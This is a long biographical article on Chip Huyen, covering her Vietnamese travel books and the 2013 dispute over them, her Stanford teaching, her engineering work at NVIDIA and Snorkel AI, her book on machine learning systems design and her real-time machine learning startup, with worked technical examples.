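# Chip Huyen: Career as Writer, Machine Learning Engineer, Founder and Teacher

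## From travel writer in Vietnam to computer science at Stanford, to 2018

Chip Huyen is a Vietnamese writer and computer scientist. Her full name is Nguyễn Thị Khánh Huyền, and readers in Vietnam know her as Huyền Chip. Engineers elsewhere know her mostly for two textbooks from the American technical publisher O'Reilly, *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) and *AI Engineering* (2025). Both cover how to turn research results into something useful for people who will depend on it, and how to keep it useful. Huyen describes her job as bringing "AI to production", and reports that *AI Engineering* was the most read book on O'Reilly's platform in 2025.

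A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. To catch payments with stolen cards, a programmer could write a rule, such as blocking any large purchase from a new country, or she could give a learning program a few million past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, and let it adjust its internal numbers until its guesses mostly match the labels. A model or program is in production when real users or businesses depend on it. A laboratory test uses a fixed file of payments, but in production new payments arrive every second, thieves change their habits, and the answer has to come while the customer is still at the till. A machine learning system is the model together with the data supply, the serving software (which passes requests to the model and returns its answers), the monitoring and the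 people that keep it working. Huyen's technical reputation rests on her writing about these systems, but she first became known as a travel writer.

### The travel books

Huyen grew up in a rice-farming village and went to a selective science high school in Hanoi. DTiNews reported in *Valiant young Vietnamese people take gap year* that she qualified for a Vietnamese university but did not go. She wanted to go to Stanford, which rejected her. She told the blogger Eugene Yan in 2020 that a speaker she had met at a conference in Malaysia then offered her a job, which she took. Bored with the job, she went to Brunei for three days in May 2010. A woman there offered to drive her back to Malaysia, and Huyen found crossing the border so easy that she decided to cross more.

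The Vietnamese press first reported Huyen's travels in 2012, describing a trip through 25 countries in two years on US$700. DTiNews' *Vietnamese girl travels to 25 countries with $700* reports that she spent four months in India and three each in Nepal and Israel, stayed with hosts she found through Couchsurfing, hitchhiked, and took whatever paid work came up. She later described the trip as lasting three years. She probably spent the extra time in South America, which Eventible's speaker biography, *Chip Huyen*, lists along with Asia and Africa. She wrote while travelling, including a column for the newspaper Tiền Phong, according to her author page on the citizen-media site Global Voices.

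The first volume of *Xách ba lô lên và Đi* ("Pack your bag and go"), subtitled *Châu Á là nhà. Đừng khóc!* ("Asia is home. Don't cry!"), came out in 2012. She wrote it in about a month and revised little because she feared editing would drain its energy, as she explained in Vietcetera's *Chip Huyen Talks Tech And Travel Writing*. The second volume, *Đừng chết ở châu Phi* ("Don't die in Africa"), followed in 2013. She later published two more Vietnamese books, *Giấc mơ Mỹ – Đường đến Stanford* ("American dream: the road to Stanford") and *Tuổi trẻ không hối tiếc* ("Youth without regrets").

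Huyen herself is the main source for how well the books sold. She supplied the figure that most biographies repeat, more than 100,000 copies for the four books together. In *About the author*, she also says that they ranked first for 2012 at the online shop Tiki.vn and that the series made the bookseller FAHASA's readers' choice list of 2014. News reports support the general picture but don't give a sales count. *Young backpacker shares tips via book* (2012), published by Tuoi Tre News in October 2012, named the first volume the September bestseller at the online bookshop Lazada Books, and about 200 young people came to a signing in Ho Chi Minh City.

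### The dispute of 2013

Huyen launched the second volume in Hanoi on 19 September 2013, and the audience pressed her with questions. Some readers did not believe the journey had happened as she told it, and others thought she had made it up altogether. Tuoi Tre News' *Young backpacker's new book causes stir* (2013) and DTiNews' *Book about young Vietnamese woman's trip stirs up controversy* record the main exchanges.

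Readers first asked about money. One commenter, whom VietNamNet quoted in *Around the world on a shoestring*, thought that visa fees alone would have used up the $700. Huyen answered that $700 was only what she had at the start. She had planned a budget of $25,000 and approached a company for sponsorship, but refused the money because of the sponsor's requirements. She therefore had to earn her way, making $10 or $15 a story from a website, $150 a week as a host in a Tanzanian casino, and 500 rupees for acting jobs in Bollywood. At times she lived on $5 a day. Readers also asked how she could find work where she did not speak the language. She said that in some countries she visited dozens of shops in a day before one hired her.

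Critics objected that consulates ask visa applicants for proof of funds, which a traveller with $700 could not show. Huyen replied that the developing countries on her route did not ask for it, that she could often buy a visa at the border, and that refusals had changed her plans more than once. South Africa rejected her three times. She could not get permission to enter Sudan from Egypt, and ended up in Ethiopia. She also admitted crossing some borders illegally. VietNamNet reported that when a representative of an online forum asked how she had got into Israel, she said she could not explain it but stood by the story, adding, "If you cannot prove that I lied, you should believe me." But the burden of proof was hers, since she had offered the book to readers as a diary.

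As evidence, she let two academics, Nguyen Lan Dung and Nguyen Hoang Anh, look through her passport. Anh said they had seen stamps from Thailand, India, Nepal, Bolivia, Zambia, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Tanzania. This makes it very hard to argue that she never left Vietnam, but the claim was 25 countries in Asia and Africa, and these are eight, one of them in South America. Neither academic was neutral, since Dung had written an introduction praising her courage and both defended her at the launch.

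Joe T. Pham, a hostile reader, challenged this evidence in *Is Huyen Cheap?* (2013), an opinion piece in Tuoi Tre News. He wrote that the professor had only leafed through the passport and given no count of countries, that Huyen would not let journalists photograph it, and that at a later press conference in Ho Chi Minh City she held it but refused to show the visas. He also alleged that she had first denied, then admitted, writing that she was fit to travel three weeks after breaking a leg bone. He quoted her as replying that people recover at different speeds. The year before, DTiNews had reported that she fractured her leg in a motorcycle accident and spent a month recovering in Nepal. If that was the same injury, the accounts differ by about a week. Years later, Huyen told Vietcetera that she had not wanted to show the passport because she felt it was her identity, and that many of the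 countries had not required a visa.

A reader, Tran Ngoc Thinh, sent a 21-page letter asking the Publishing Department of the Ministry of Information and Communications to suspend the book. On 27 September the department said it had asked both publishers to work with the author to clear up readers' doubts, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Publishers requested to work with backpacker on controversial book* (2013). The director of Văn học, one of the publishers, promised to do so and said he had already had her cut some sensitive details from the draft. The co-publisher, Quảng Văn, stood by her answers and declined to say more.

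The book was not recalled. Chu Van Hoa, the head of the department, said that fictitious content was no ground for stopping publication and that the author and publisher would correct the information in the next edition. The headline and opening of VietNamNet's report on the decision, *Thrift travel book revealed as hoax will not be recalled*, are much stronger than the body. According to the opening, Huyen admitted that she made up much of the story. According to the body, she admitted exaggerating "some details"; it gives two examples, an illegal crossing of the Malawi border and the visa to Israel, and does not quote her. She made no such admission in her account to Vietcetera, where she said that the story was true, that people refused to believe it, and that the media "capitalized on" rumours.

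It is fair to say that she travelled widely, though according to one news report she conceded exaggerating at least two episodes. It remained unclear how many of the 25 countries her passport would have confirmed, what she earned and spent along the way, and whether the promised corrections to the second volume ever appeared. VietNamNet noted that the book was still at the top of the bestseller lists.

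### Stanford and the move to computer science

Huyen applied to Stanford a second time and got in. She told Yan that writing her columns and two books had improved her English and helped her write better admission essays. Elsewhere in the same interview, she said writing was why Stanford accepted her, which is plausible, though she was guessing at the admissions office's reasons. WVR's *Huyen Chip's book reprinted just 10 days after release* adds that she went on a scholarship and for a time hid her past as an author because she worried that nobody would believe a writer could program.

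In a July 2017 post, Huyen (2017) wrote that she had just finished the third year of her undergraduate degree, which implies that she started at Stanford in autumn 2014. By October 2018 she was writing about life after graduation. She has a bachelor's and a master's degree from Stanford, according to Vietcetera, and the master's is in computer science, according to Eventible. If she had finished both degrees by October 2018, they took her about four years.

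According to the 2017 post, she came to Stanford planning to study journalism or something in the social sciences; in *Building ML teams and finding ML jobs* (2021), an interview for the podcast Talk Python, she remembered the plan as script writing. As a girl she had thought programming was the most boring job in the world. Then she took an introductory course in which the exercises were games, and found out that her classmates' internships paid about what her family earned in a year. A calculus professor called her in and advised her to take an easier class. She worked as a teaching assistant for the introductory programming courses, at first for pocket money, and went to office hours constantly for the courses she was taking herself.

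Huyen had not written code before college, but Global Voices described her in about 2011 as a well-known technology blogger who had co-organised events such as BarCamp Saigon and worked on product design for internet companies in Vietnam and Malaysia. This makes her a little less of an outsider than she likes to say. She told the machine learning company Weights & Biases that she came from as far outside technology as one can imagine.

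### The TensorFlow course

In the summer after her second year, Huyen interned at Primer, a very small company in San Francisco that built software for analysing text. She had written to its founder, Sean Gourley, after watching his TED talk. At Primer she began to use TensorFlow, a free software library from Google Brain for building neural networks, but could not find good material for learning it. Back at Stanford, she asked her professors to teach a course on it. They had no time and suggested she teach it herself, since Stanford lets students initiate courses.

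TensorFlow in those days made the programmer work in two stages. First she described a calculation as a graph, in which each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and the links between nodes carry arrays of numbers called tensors. Nothing happened yet. Then she opened a session and fed in data, and the library ran the graph, spreading the work over several processors or machines if she had them. Take linear regression, one of the simplest models in the course, which predicts a quantity *y* from an input *x* as *wx* + *b*. The graph contains the prediction and also its squared error, *L* = (*y* − *wx* − *b*)². Because TensorFlow holds the entire chain of operations, it can work out how *L* changes when *w* or *b* changes, and move each of them a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

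*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, and the same for *b*,

where η sets the size of the step. After enough examples the line fits. A neural network trains in the same way with far more adjustable numbers, in layers that each work on the output of the one before; deep learning means using many layers.

"TensorFlow for Deep Learning Research" (CS 20SI) ran from January to March 2017, with two fifty-minute classes a week and three assignments. According to the Stanford (2017) course page, it progressed from linear regression to convolutional networks, which suit images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences. Students applied them to translation, printed character recognition and word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. The syllabus also covered how to structure a model's code and track experiments, the topics closest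 to Huyen's later subject.

Huyen's course had 20 places and drew more than 350 applications. Over half the students she taught were already on master's or doctoral programmes. That July, she wrote a post that opened by confessing she felt like a fraud. "I'm not an expert," she wrote; she had wanted a class where she could learn alongside others, and nobody else would run it. She put the slides and notes online, and the course reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum that programmers read. A company that had earlier rejected her wrote to ask if she was still interested. She did not take this as a measure of her ability, observing that friends who were better programmers could not find decent jobs because their résumés lacked the right buzzwords.

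She taught the course again in early 2018, this time with two student helpers and two advisers, one of them Christopher Manning, a leading researcher on language processing (Stanford, 2018). The code reached more people than the rest of the course. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 10,300 users have starred it and more than 4,300 have made copies to modify, according to Ecosyste.ms' *stanford-tensorflow-tutorials*.

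### Early technical jobs

Huyen became creative director in 2012 at Cốc Cốc, a Vietnamese company with a search engine and a web browser. She suggested ideas for products before launch, connected the firm with local businesses and worked on the browser, which started as a side project and by her account reached 23 million users. This was product work rather than programming, since she learned to code only at Stanford. Eventible's biography also lists the news site Baomoi.com among her employers, but gives no role or date.

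Huyen's jobs during her Stanford years were all student jobs. A copy of her CV, Stackforce's *Chip Huyen*, dates the Primer internship to July to September 2016 and says she implemented methods from research papers to see whether the company could use them. It lists her as a research assistant at Netflix from June to September 2017, exploring approaches to machine translation. She told Vietcetera that Netflix seldom took interns and that she was a rare exception. A manager had contacted her directly, and she started without any orientation. Refound's *Chip Huyen* calls her "a former AI researcher at Netflix", which refers to this three-month summer job between her third and fourth years.

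Huyen joined the chip maker NVIDIA as an intern in July 2018, and the internship led to her first full-time job after college. She had once assumed that she wanted to do AI research, but during three months off to travel, she noticed that she read and wrote every day and never opened a paper. She was also tempted to write full time. In an October 2018 post, Huyen (2018) weighed spending a year on a South American beach against the risk of being unable to return to such a fast-moving field. A professor she consulted was puzzled that she thought she had to choose. She settled on a full-time job in technology, setting aside at least twenty hours a week for writing.

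## Engineering at NVIDIA and Snorkel AI, and the Stanford systems course, 2018 to 2022

### NVIDIA, NeMo and lazynlp

Huyen told Yan that NVIDIA approached her because of her TensorFlow course. She asked her manager about turning the internship into a job and had an offer the next day. In her October 2018 post, Huyen wrote that she liked being able to choose her own projects, from research to large-scale production. People had already asked her to co-found companies. She said she would start one only if she had a problem she wanted to spend her life on, believed she could solve it, and had a co-founder she could get along with for years. She met none of these conditions, so she would work for somebody else first.

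Her main published work from NVIDIA is on NeMo, an open-source toolkit for assembling neural networks from reusable parts. *NeMo* (Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists Huyen Nguyen third of fourteen authors, with an NVIDIA address beginning "chipn", but does not list individual contributions. It also cites a paper on Jasper, the speech recognition network that serves as NeMo's main example, whose eight authors include an "H. Nguyen", presumably her.

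NeMo deals with a kind of bug that is hard to see. A batch of speech recordings is an array with three axes: recording, time and sound channel. Ordinary libraries such as TensorFlow check the lengths of these axes but not their meanings. Suppose one programmer writes an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, whose output has its axes in the order time, recording, channel. Another writes a decoder, which turns that representation into text, and expects the order recording, time, channel. The lengths of the first two axes vary anyway, so the program runs without an error, but the model never learns.

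NeMo's building block is a "neural module", such as an encoder or a decoder. The module's author declares what each axis of its inputs and outputs means. When a programmer connects two modules, NeMo compares these declarations before it calculates anything. For the encoder and decoder above, it would report that they match except that the axes are swapped, and stop. The declared types also form a hierarchy. A spectrogram (a record of how strong each pitch is at each moment) is a kind of channel, so a module that accepts any channel accepts a spectrogram, but one that requires a spectrogram rejects an unspecified channel. NeMo also rejects a connection if the sizes differ, say 64 values against 40.

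This makes it easier to swap parts. Kuchaiev and colleagues built one speech recogniser from a data loader, the Jasper encoder, a decoder and a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). For a recogniser of a different design, they kept the loader and encoder, replaced the decoder and loss function, and added a small connector because the dimensions differed. They also trained an English–German translation model in about 15 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips, to show that the extra layer does not slow training much. They did not measure how much debugging the type checks save.

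Huyen also wrote lazynlp, a small library for collecting text to train language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, and in *lazynlp* Huyen explained how one person could collect more. She started from 23 million links that had earned at least three points on Reddit. The library removes repeated links, downloads the pages and strips out everything except the text. It then drops pages that share too many eight-word sequences with text already collected. Around half the links were dead, which left roughly 10 million pages, or 50 gigabytes, and out-of-copyright books added another 14 gigabytes. With 30 copies of the script running at once, a gigabyte took three hours. She put the whole job at five days, though 50 gigabytes at that rate would take a little over six. She compared her collection with OpenAI's only by size and did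 not report training a model on it. About 2,200 GitHub users have starred the library, according to SourcePulse's *lazynlp*.

### Snorkel AI and programmatic labelling

Huyen left NVIDIA in December 2019 for Snorkel AI, a startup that had grown out of Stanford's AI laboratory. She had no complaint about NVIDIA, but wrote in her farewell post that she wanted "a different environment to learn a different set of skills". Snorkel AI was still operating in secret, so she called it only an early-stage startup working on machine learning production.

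Huyen's accounts of how she came to join Snorkel AI differ slightly. She told Yan that she had read the founders' papers and written to them. On Talk Python, she recalled that the company had approached her and that her first reaction was "another startup from Stanford". In both versions, a paper won her over. She then looked at the code and was surprised to find it clean and full of tests, because she had expected PhD students to be bad engineers.

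The founders' idea was to replace hand-labelling with rules. Marking tens of thousands of messages as spam or not spam, one at a time, is slow and expensive. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), people instead write labelling functions, short programs that each take an example and either assign a label or abstain. These rules can be crude and can contradict each other, because the system combines their results.

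For example, a spam filter might combine three rules. The first votes "spam" if a message asks for money, and its votes are right 70% of the time. The second votes "spam" if there is a link, and its votes are right 60% of the time. The third votes "honest" if the sender is in the address book, and its votes are right 90% of the time. If half of all messages are spam and the rules err independently, a spam vote from a rule with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of spam by *a*/(1 − *a*), and an honest vote divides them by the same factor.

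| Message | Asks for money | Has a link | Known sender | Majority | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger wants a transfer through a link | spam | spam | abstains | spam | 78% |
| Colleague sends a link to a report | abstains | spam | honest | tie | 14% |
| Friend sends a payment link for dinner | spam | spam | honest | spam | 28% |
| Stranger proposes a meeting | abstains | abstains | abstains | none | 50% |

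For the dinner message, the odds of spam are (7/3 × 3/2) ÷ 9, or about 0.39 to 1, which is a 28% chance. A simple majority vote gets this message wrong because two weak rules outvote one strong rule.

The program has to estimate the rules' accuracies from their votes alone. The simplest case is three rules that always vote and make independent mistakes. Two rules with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *g* satisfies 2*g* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The three pairs of rules give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the first and second rules agree 54% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 58%, the only solution in which every rule is more accurate than a coin toss is 70%, 60% and 90%. Snorkel handles abstentions and larger sets of rules by searching for the accuracies that make the observed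 votes most probable.

The weak point is the assumption that the rules are independent. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A program that assumes independence rates the five identical rules as perfect and the accurate ones as worthless. Snorkel therefore also estimates which rules depend on each other.

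The last step is to train an ordinary model on the combined labels and the certainty of each. The model can pick up patterns that no rule covers. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, all 33 rules abstained on a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, but the trained network classified it correctly. In the inventors' user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast as with hand labeling, and the models scored 45.5% higher on average than ones trained on seven hours of hand labels. The benefit of weighting the votes varied by task. Weighting beat a plain majority vote by 7 percentage points on radiology reports and by 0.1 on a chemistry task, where the rules seldom overlapped.

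Huyen joined Snorkel AI two years after this paper and did not invent the method. The company gives her title as machine learning engineer and open source lead. She told Talk Python that she first built the part of the platform that handles models. After the company launched publicly, it had more enquiries than it could answer, and she began spending most of her time talking to customers. She had joined for this kind of experience, and had told the founders at the start that she wanted to learn how to build her own company. She left in early 2021 to do so.

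### Career advice

Huyen wrote about each job as she left it. In the 2019 post she advised people to choose a team for its people, ask a colleague there to be their mentor, and ask their manager exactly what the next promotion requires. She had looked forward to setting her own hours but got nothing done until she kept fixed ones. She also recommended having a career outside the job, such as side projects or writing, to be less dependent on the employer.

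When Huyen left Snorkel, she wrote *7 reasons not to join a startup and 1 reason to*, warning about long hours, hurried code, few mentors, inexperienced managers, unwanted chores, no career ladder and poor odds of getting rich. Her one reason to join was how much she had learned, from structuring code to hiring and sales, and she said she would do it again. She insisted that the post was not about Snorkel, though her most vivid example of long hours is her first day there, when she left at seven in the evening and was the first to go.

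To compare pay, she imagined an engineer with two or three years' experience who joins a startup as its fifteenth engineer. The base salary might be $120,000, compared with $160,000 at a large company, and later funding rounds would shrink the engineer's share of the startup to between 0.02% and 0.1%. Her probabilities are rough guesses.

| Outcome | Probability | Shares, over four years | Total pay per year |
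|---|---|---|---|
| Startup fails | 80% | nothing | $120,000 |
| Goes public at $1 billion | 5% | $200,000–1 million | $170,000–270,000 |
| Goes public at $10 billion | 0.5% | $2–10 million | $620,000–2.62 million |
| Goes public at $100 billion | 0.05% | $20–100 million | $5–25 million |
| Another company buys it | 14.45% | $0–8 million | $120,000–2.12 million |

The top figure in the second row should be $370,000, but the error doesn't affect her point. She estimated that the same engineer at a company like Google would earn $250,000 in the first year and $360,000 in the fourth, about $1.2 million in all. Four years of startup salary come to $480,000, and the three chances of going public add about $90,000 on average, taking the middle of each range. Startups that get bought would have to pay their fifteenth engineer around $4.4 million on average to close the gap, which is hard to believe.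 Startups would still look like a bad way to get rich even if her guesses were some way off.

She thought people should join for other reasons anyway. In *Startups or big companies*, part of her free online book about machine learning interviews, Huyen (2021) told readers who did not know what they wanted from a job to choose the one that would teach them most.

### From notes to a Stanford course

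Huyen had learned from teaching TensorFlow how quickly technical material goes out of date. She recalled on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free* that after version 2.0 of the library came out in 2019, she would have had to redo about 80% of her tutorials to teach the course again. She did not want to, and started asking more experienced people which parts of the field change slowly. She settled on system design, meaning how the parts of a machine learning system fit together and the trade-offs of each choice.

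Huyen put a first set of notes on GitHub in November 2019. She had planned the material as one chapter of her interview book, but it kept growing. The notes covered four stages, which Changelog's *A booklet on machine learning systems design with exercises* lists as project setup, data pipeline, modelling and serving, and ended with design exercises. Huyen thinks the exercises made the notes popular, because people used them to practise for job interviews. By April 2026 the notes had about 10,300 GitHub stars, according to Star History.

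Meanwhile, Huyen had been talking to Stanford's computer science department since early 2019 about returning to teach. *Course announcement* (Huyen, 2020) introduced the resulting course, CS 329S, Machine Learning Systems Design. The ten-week plan began with when to use machine learning, then covered data, training sets, model building, deployment, monitoring and hardware, and ended with how projects fit into a business and why they fail. Students had to know machine learning already. A final project counted for at least half the grade, and three short assignments and class participation made up the rest.

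The course first ran from January to March 2021 and was held online. Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* shows that engineers described the systems at Netflix, Slack and Spotify, a venture investor lectured on business, and students presented their projects at a public demo day. KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Systems Design* (2021) recommended the free materials to readers who had finished introductory tutorials but still did not know how to design a real system. Huyen taught the course again on campus from January to March 2022, and Stanford lists recordings of 24 student demos from that year. In class, students worked on problems such as how to design Twitter's trending hashtags. The university's 2022–23 catalogue still listed the course, though that does not confirm it was taught that year.

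### *Designing Machine Learning Systems*

Huyen turned the lecture notes into *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, which O'Reilly published in June 2022. In *Books*, she summarises its principle as judging every design decision by whether it helps the whole system meet its objectives. The chapters follow a system from its business goal to its maintenance, and she gives the reasoning for each stage in her talks and course notes.

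A team should begin with the business goal because a more accurate model does not always serve it. A competition has one score to beat, but in a company one colleague wants accuracy, another wants fast answers, and a third wants to show as many ads as possible without annoying people. On Talk Python, Huyen gave an example of a correct prediction with an awful result. A retailer predicted which customers were pregnant and sent baby advertisements to a teenager's home before her family knew.

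Data and features come next. A feature is one input value to the model, such as the number of purchases made with a card in the last ten minutes. In *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, a course note she reused for the book's eighth chapter, Huyen (2022) describes a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs. If it is trained on recordings from quiet hospital rooms, it will do badly on phone recordings with traffic in the background.

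A feature can also correct a bias that the system creates. A music service shows song A above song B because A scored slightly higher. More people click on A because it is on top, the service counts those clicks as evidence of quality, and A's score rises further. Engineers can add a feature that records whether a song appeared first, so the model can learn how much the top position increases clicks. They then set that feature to "no" for every new song the model ranks. Huyen calls this version naive and also suggests showing some songs at random, which gives fairer evidence but annoys listeners.

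An average score can hide a model's failures in the cases that matter. Most people would not use a car that drives safely 99.99% of the time but might kill its passenger the rest of the time. A recommender may look accurate only because it does well on popular items, so an evaluator should score popular and obscure items separately.

Huyen thinks that most machine learning engineering, including deployment, is ordinary engineering. She cites two Google engineers, Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, who studied 96 breakdowns of one large machine learning pipeline and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as scheduler errors. The finding fits her view, though it covers only one pipeline at one company.

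Machine learning models are harder to monitor than other software because a broken model often keeps producing output instead of visibly crashing. For example, people who cannot read the original text may not notice that a translation is wrong. The correct answers needed to check a model's predictions may also arrive late. Card holders typically have one to three months to dispute a payment, so a bank that waits for disputes before checking its fraud model may miss fraud for months.

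### When the data changes

Huyen opens the chapter on monitoring with a story from an executive whose company paid consultants to build a model of grocery demand. It worked well at first but stayed the same as shoppers changed. A year later, it was causing the company to order too much of some items, which spoiled, and too little of others. Nobody at the company could repair the model, so the company had to choose between paying consultants again and hiring a team.

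This is a data distribution shift: the data a model meets in use no longer follows the pattern of the data it learned from. Write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the thing to predict. *P*(*X*) is then how common each kind of input is, and *P*(*Y*|*X*) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Huyen distinguishes three kinds of shift:

- **Covariate shift**: *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same.
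- **Label shift**: *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same.
- **Concept drift**: *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes and *P*(*X*) stays the same.

House prices in San Francisco are her example of concept drift. A three-bedroom home might sell for $2,000,000 before the pandemic, but for $1,500,000 after many people left the city. A model trained on the old sales still predicts $2,000,000, a third too much. The home's bedrooms, floor area and street are the same, so an engineer who monitors only the inputs sees nothing wrong. Huyen points out that most industry tools monitor the inputs, because the true answers arrive slowly. Here the error shows up only as new sales close, and the fix is to retrain the model on them.

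Covariate shift needs a different treatment. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which free users will start to pay, and 2% of poorer users and 10% of richer users do. The training data is 80% poorer users and 20% richer users, but an advertising campaign then changes the mix to 40% poorer and 60% richer. The two rates still hold, but most users are now richer, and the training data contains few users like them. Engineers who know the new mix can weight each training example by its group's new share divided by its old one, which gives richer users a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and poorer users a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8). Huyen admits that engineers rarely know the new mix in advance.

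Her note wrongly says that a breast cancer model whose training data contains too many women over 40 is a case of label shift as well as covariate shift. She reasons that cancer patients are equally likely to be over 40 in the training data and in the population, but the proportions differ. If the risk is 2% above 40 and 0.5% below, and 80% of the women in the training data are over 40, then 94% of the patients there are over 40, compared with 80% in a population split evenly by age. *P*(*X*|*Y*) changes as well as the share of cancer cases, so the example does not meet her own definition of label shift.

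To detect a shift, many companies compare simple statistics, such as a feature's average last month and today. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more thorough. For every value, it compares the share of data points below that value in each of the two sets, then reports the largest difference. However, it works on only one feature at a time and raises many false alarms. Huyen's rule of thumb is to worry about a difference if a small sample reveals it, but not if detecting it takes a huge one. She also warns that many apparent shifts are bugs, such as when someone starts recording age in months instead of years.

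Many companies retrain their models on a schedule, which they often choose by gut feeling. In the following chapter, *Continual Learning and Test in Production* (previewed by O'Reilly), Huyen argues for updating models continually and calls this "largely an infrastructural problem", one that her next company would work on.

### A technical book without code

Some early readers objected that the book was not technical because it had no code snippets. Huyen replied, and repeated on SuperDataScience in 2026, that an engineer's job is also to think about problems and find lasting solutions, and that narrow skills are the easiest to automate. She has a good case, because code would have tied the book to particular tools, as it had tied her TensorFlow tutorials, and a chapter that separates *P*(*X*) from *P*(*Y*|*X*) is technical. But code would also have helped readers, who can see at once that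 an author made a mistake when a program fails. The slip about breast cancer is the kind of mistake a ten-line simulation would have caught. Even without code, the book had appeared in ten other languages by 2026.

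## Claypot AI and its sale to Voltron Data, 2021 to 2024

Claypot AI, which Huyen went on to found, worked on real-time machine learning, which means making predictions on request from data that is seconds or minutes old and updating models soon after new data arrives. She had written a post about the subject in December 2020, shortly before leaving Snorkel AI. For it, she talked to engineers at about a dozen internet companies in the United States, Europe and China. Some companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the infrastructure and were already seeing returns, while others still doubted it had any value. Huyen (2022), a sequel, drew on conversations with about 30 companies, most of them in technology.

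### Predictions in advance and on request

Many companies began with batch prediction, in which a program runs the model for every user every few hours and stores the results. When a user visits, the website looks up the stored result. This works if the company can list all the inputs beforehand, as Netflix can list its subscribers. But someone who has watched horror films all week and searches for a comedy tonight will keep getting horror recommendations until the next run, and an online shop has no stored results for a first-time visitor.

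Batch prediction also generates predictions that nobody uses. Huyen gave the example of the food delivery company Grubhub, which in 2020 had 31 million users and 622,000 orders a day. She estimated that if only 2% of an app's users log in each day, 98% of its daily predictions would go unused. Grubhub's own share would be somewhat smaller, because its figure counts orders and some people browse without ordering.

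In online prediction, the model runs only when a request arrives and must respond within milliseconds to seconds. Engineers can make predictions faster by storing the model's numbers less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's language ability.

A model that answers on request may still rely on old data, depending on how the company computes its features. Batch features come from historical records and change only when a scheduled job runs. Online features come from fresh data. A program can compute them when the request arrives, which gives the freshest values but makes the customer wait. Or it can follow a stream, a continuous record of events such as bookings and payments, and update the features after each event. The model then looks up the latest values,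 which may be a few seconds old. Apache Kafka is the most common tool for carrying streams, and Apache Flink is the most common for computing on them. To estimate a delivery time, DoorDash might combine a restaurant's average preparation time (a batch feature), the distance to the customer (computed on request) and the number of orders in the kitchen (from the stream).

### Six purchases in ten minutes

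Huyen's main example in the 2020 post was a ride-sharing app where people pay with stolen cards, often for several rides in a row. In a version with invented numbers, a thief attempts six $100 purchases, two minutes apart. The model uses one feature, the number of purchases attempted on the card in the previous ten minutes, and rejects a purchase if the count is three or more. One company computes the count at two in the morning, while the card's owner is asleep, and another uses a count that is always one minute old.

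| Purchase | Time | Count from overnight | Count one minute old |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14:00 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 14:02 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 14:04 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 14:06 | 0 | 3 (refused) |
| Fifth | 14:08 | 0 | 4 (refused) |
| Sixth | 14:10 | 0 | 5 (refused) |

The two companies use the same model, but the first loses $600 and the second $300. Even one minute can be too long, because if the thief made all six purchases within 50 seconds, the second company's count would be zero each time. The company would catch him only if it computed the count on request.

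### Keeping training and use consistent

Data scientists usually develop a model in Python on stored data, while Kafka and Flink run on Java and Scala. A company may therefore have one program that computes a feature for training and another, perhaps maintained by a different team, that computes it in live use. Suppose the training program counts every attempted purchase, but the live program counts only successful ones. If the thief mistypes the security code on his first two attempts, then at his fourth attempt the training program would count three earlier purchases, but the live program would count only one, and the purchase would go through. Engineers call this mismatch training–serving skew, and it is hard to notice because neither program crashes.

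The training data must also contain each feature's value at the time of the purchase. The first purchase should have a count of zero, the second a count of one, and so on. If a program instead attached the final count of six to every purchase, the model would learn to recognise fraud by a number that isn't available in use until the theft is over.

One remedy is to save the feature values that the live system used and train on those later, which Huyen called "log and wait" in a 2022 post. But a new feature has no saved values, so the team must either wait for them to accumulate or compute past values from old events, which is known as backfilling. Stream processors are slow at backfilling because their designers optimised them for events that keep arriving, not for years of stored history.

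A feature platform takes over this work. In her post *Self-serve feature platforms* (January 2023), Huyen defined it as a system that handles feature engineering, computes the features and serves them to models. Her example was Feathr, which LinkedIn used for dozens of applications, including search and advertising. A feature store is narrower. When she wrote the 2022 post, many feature stores on sale kept computed values but left most of the computing to the customer.

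With a platform, a data scientist defines the ten-minute count once, and the platform computes it from stored events for training and from live events in use. Databricks' *What is a feature platform* describes a version in which she writes the definition in Python and requests the training data with a single command. The platform then backfills the feature and matches each past purchase with its value at that moment. A single definition removes the most obvious source of skew, but not every source. If a payment record reaches the stream three minutes late, the live count misses it but the stored history includes it, so an accurate backfill has to reproduce the delay.

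### Updating the model

Fresh features are of limited use to a model trained on outdated patterns. On Black Friday, for instance, shoppers behave unlike on any other day, so a shop has little history to train on and its model has to adapt that day. Most companies retrain from scratch each time they update a model. Huyen wanted them to continue training the existing model on new data, which requires far less data. A company that retrains from scratch every month might use three months of data, while one that continues training every day needs only the last day's. Grubhub cut its training costs 45-fold by switching from daily retraining from scratch to daily continued training.

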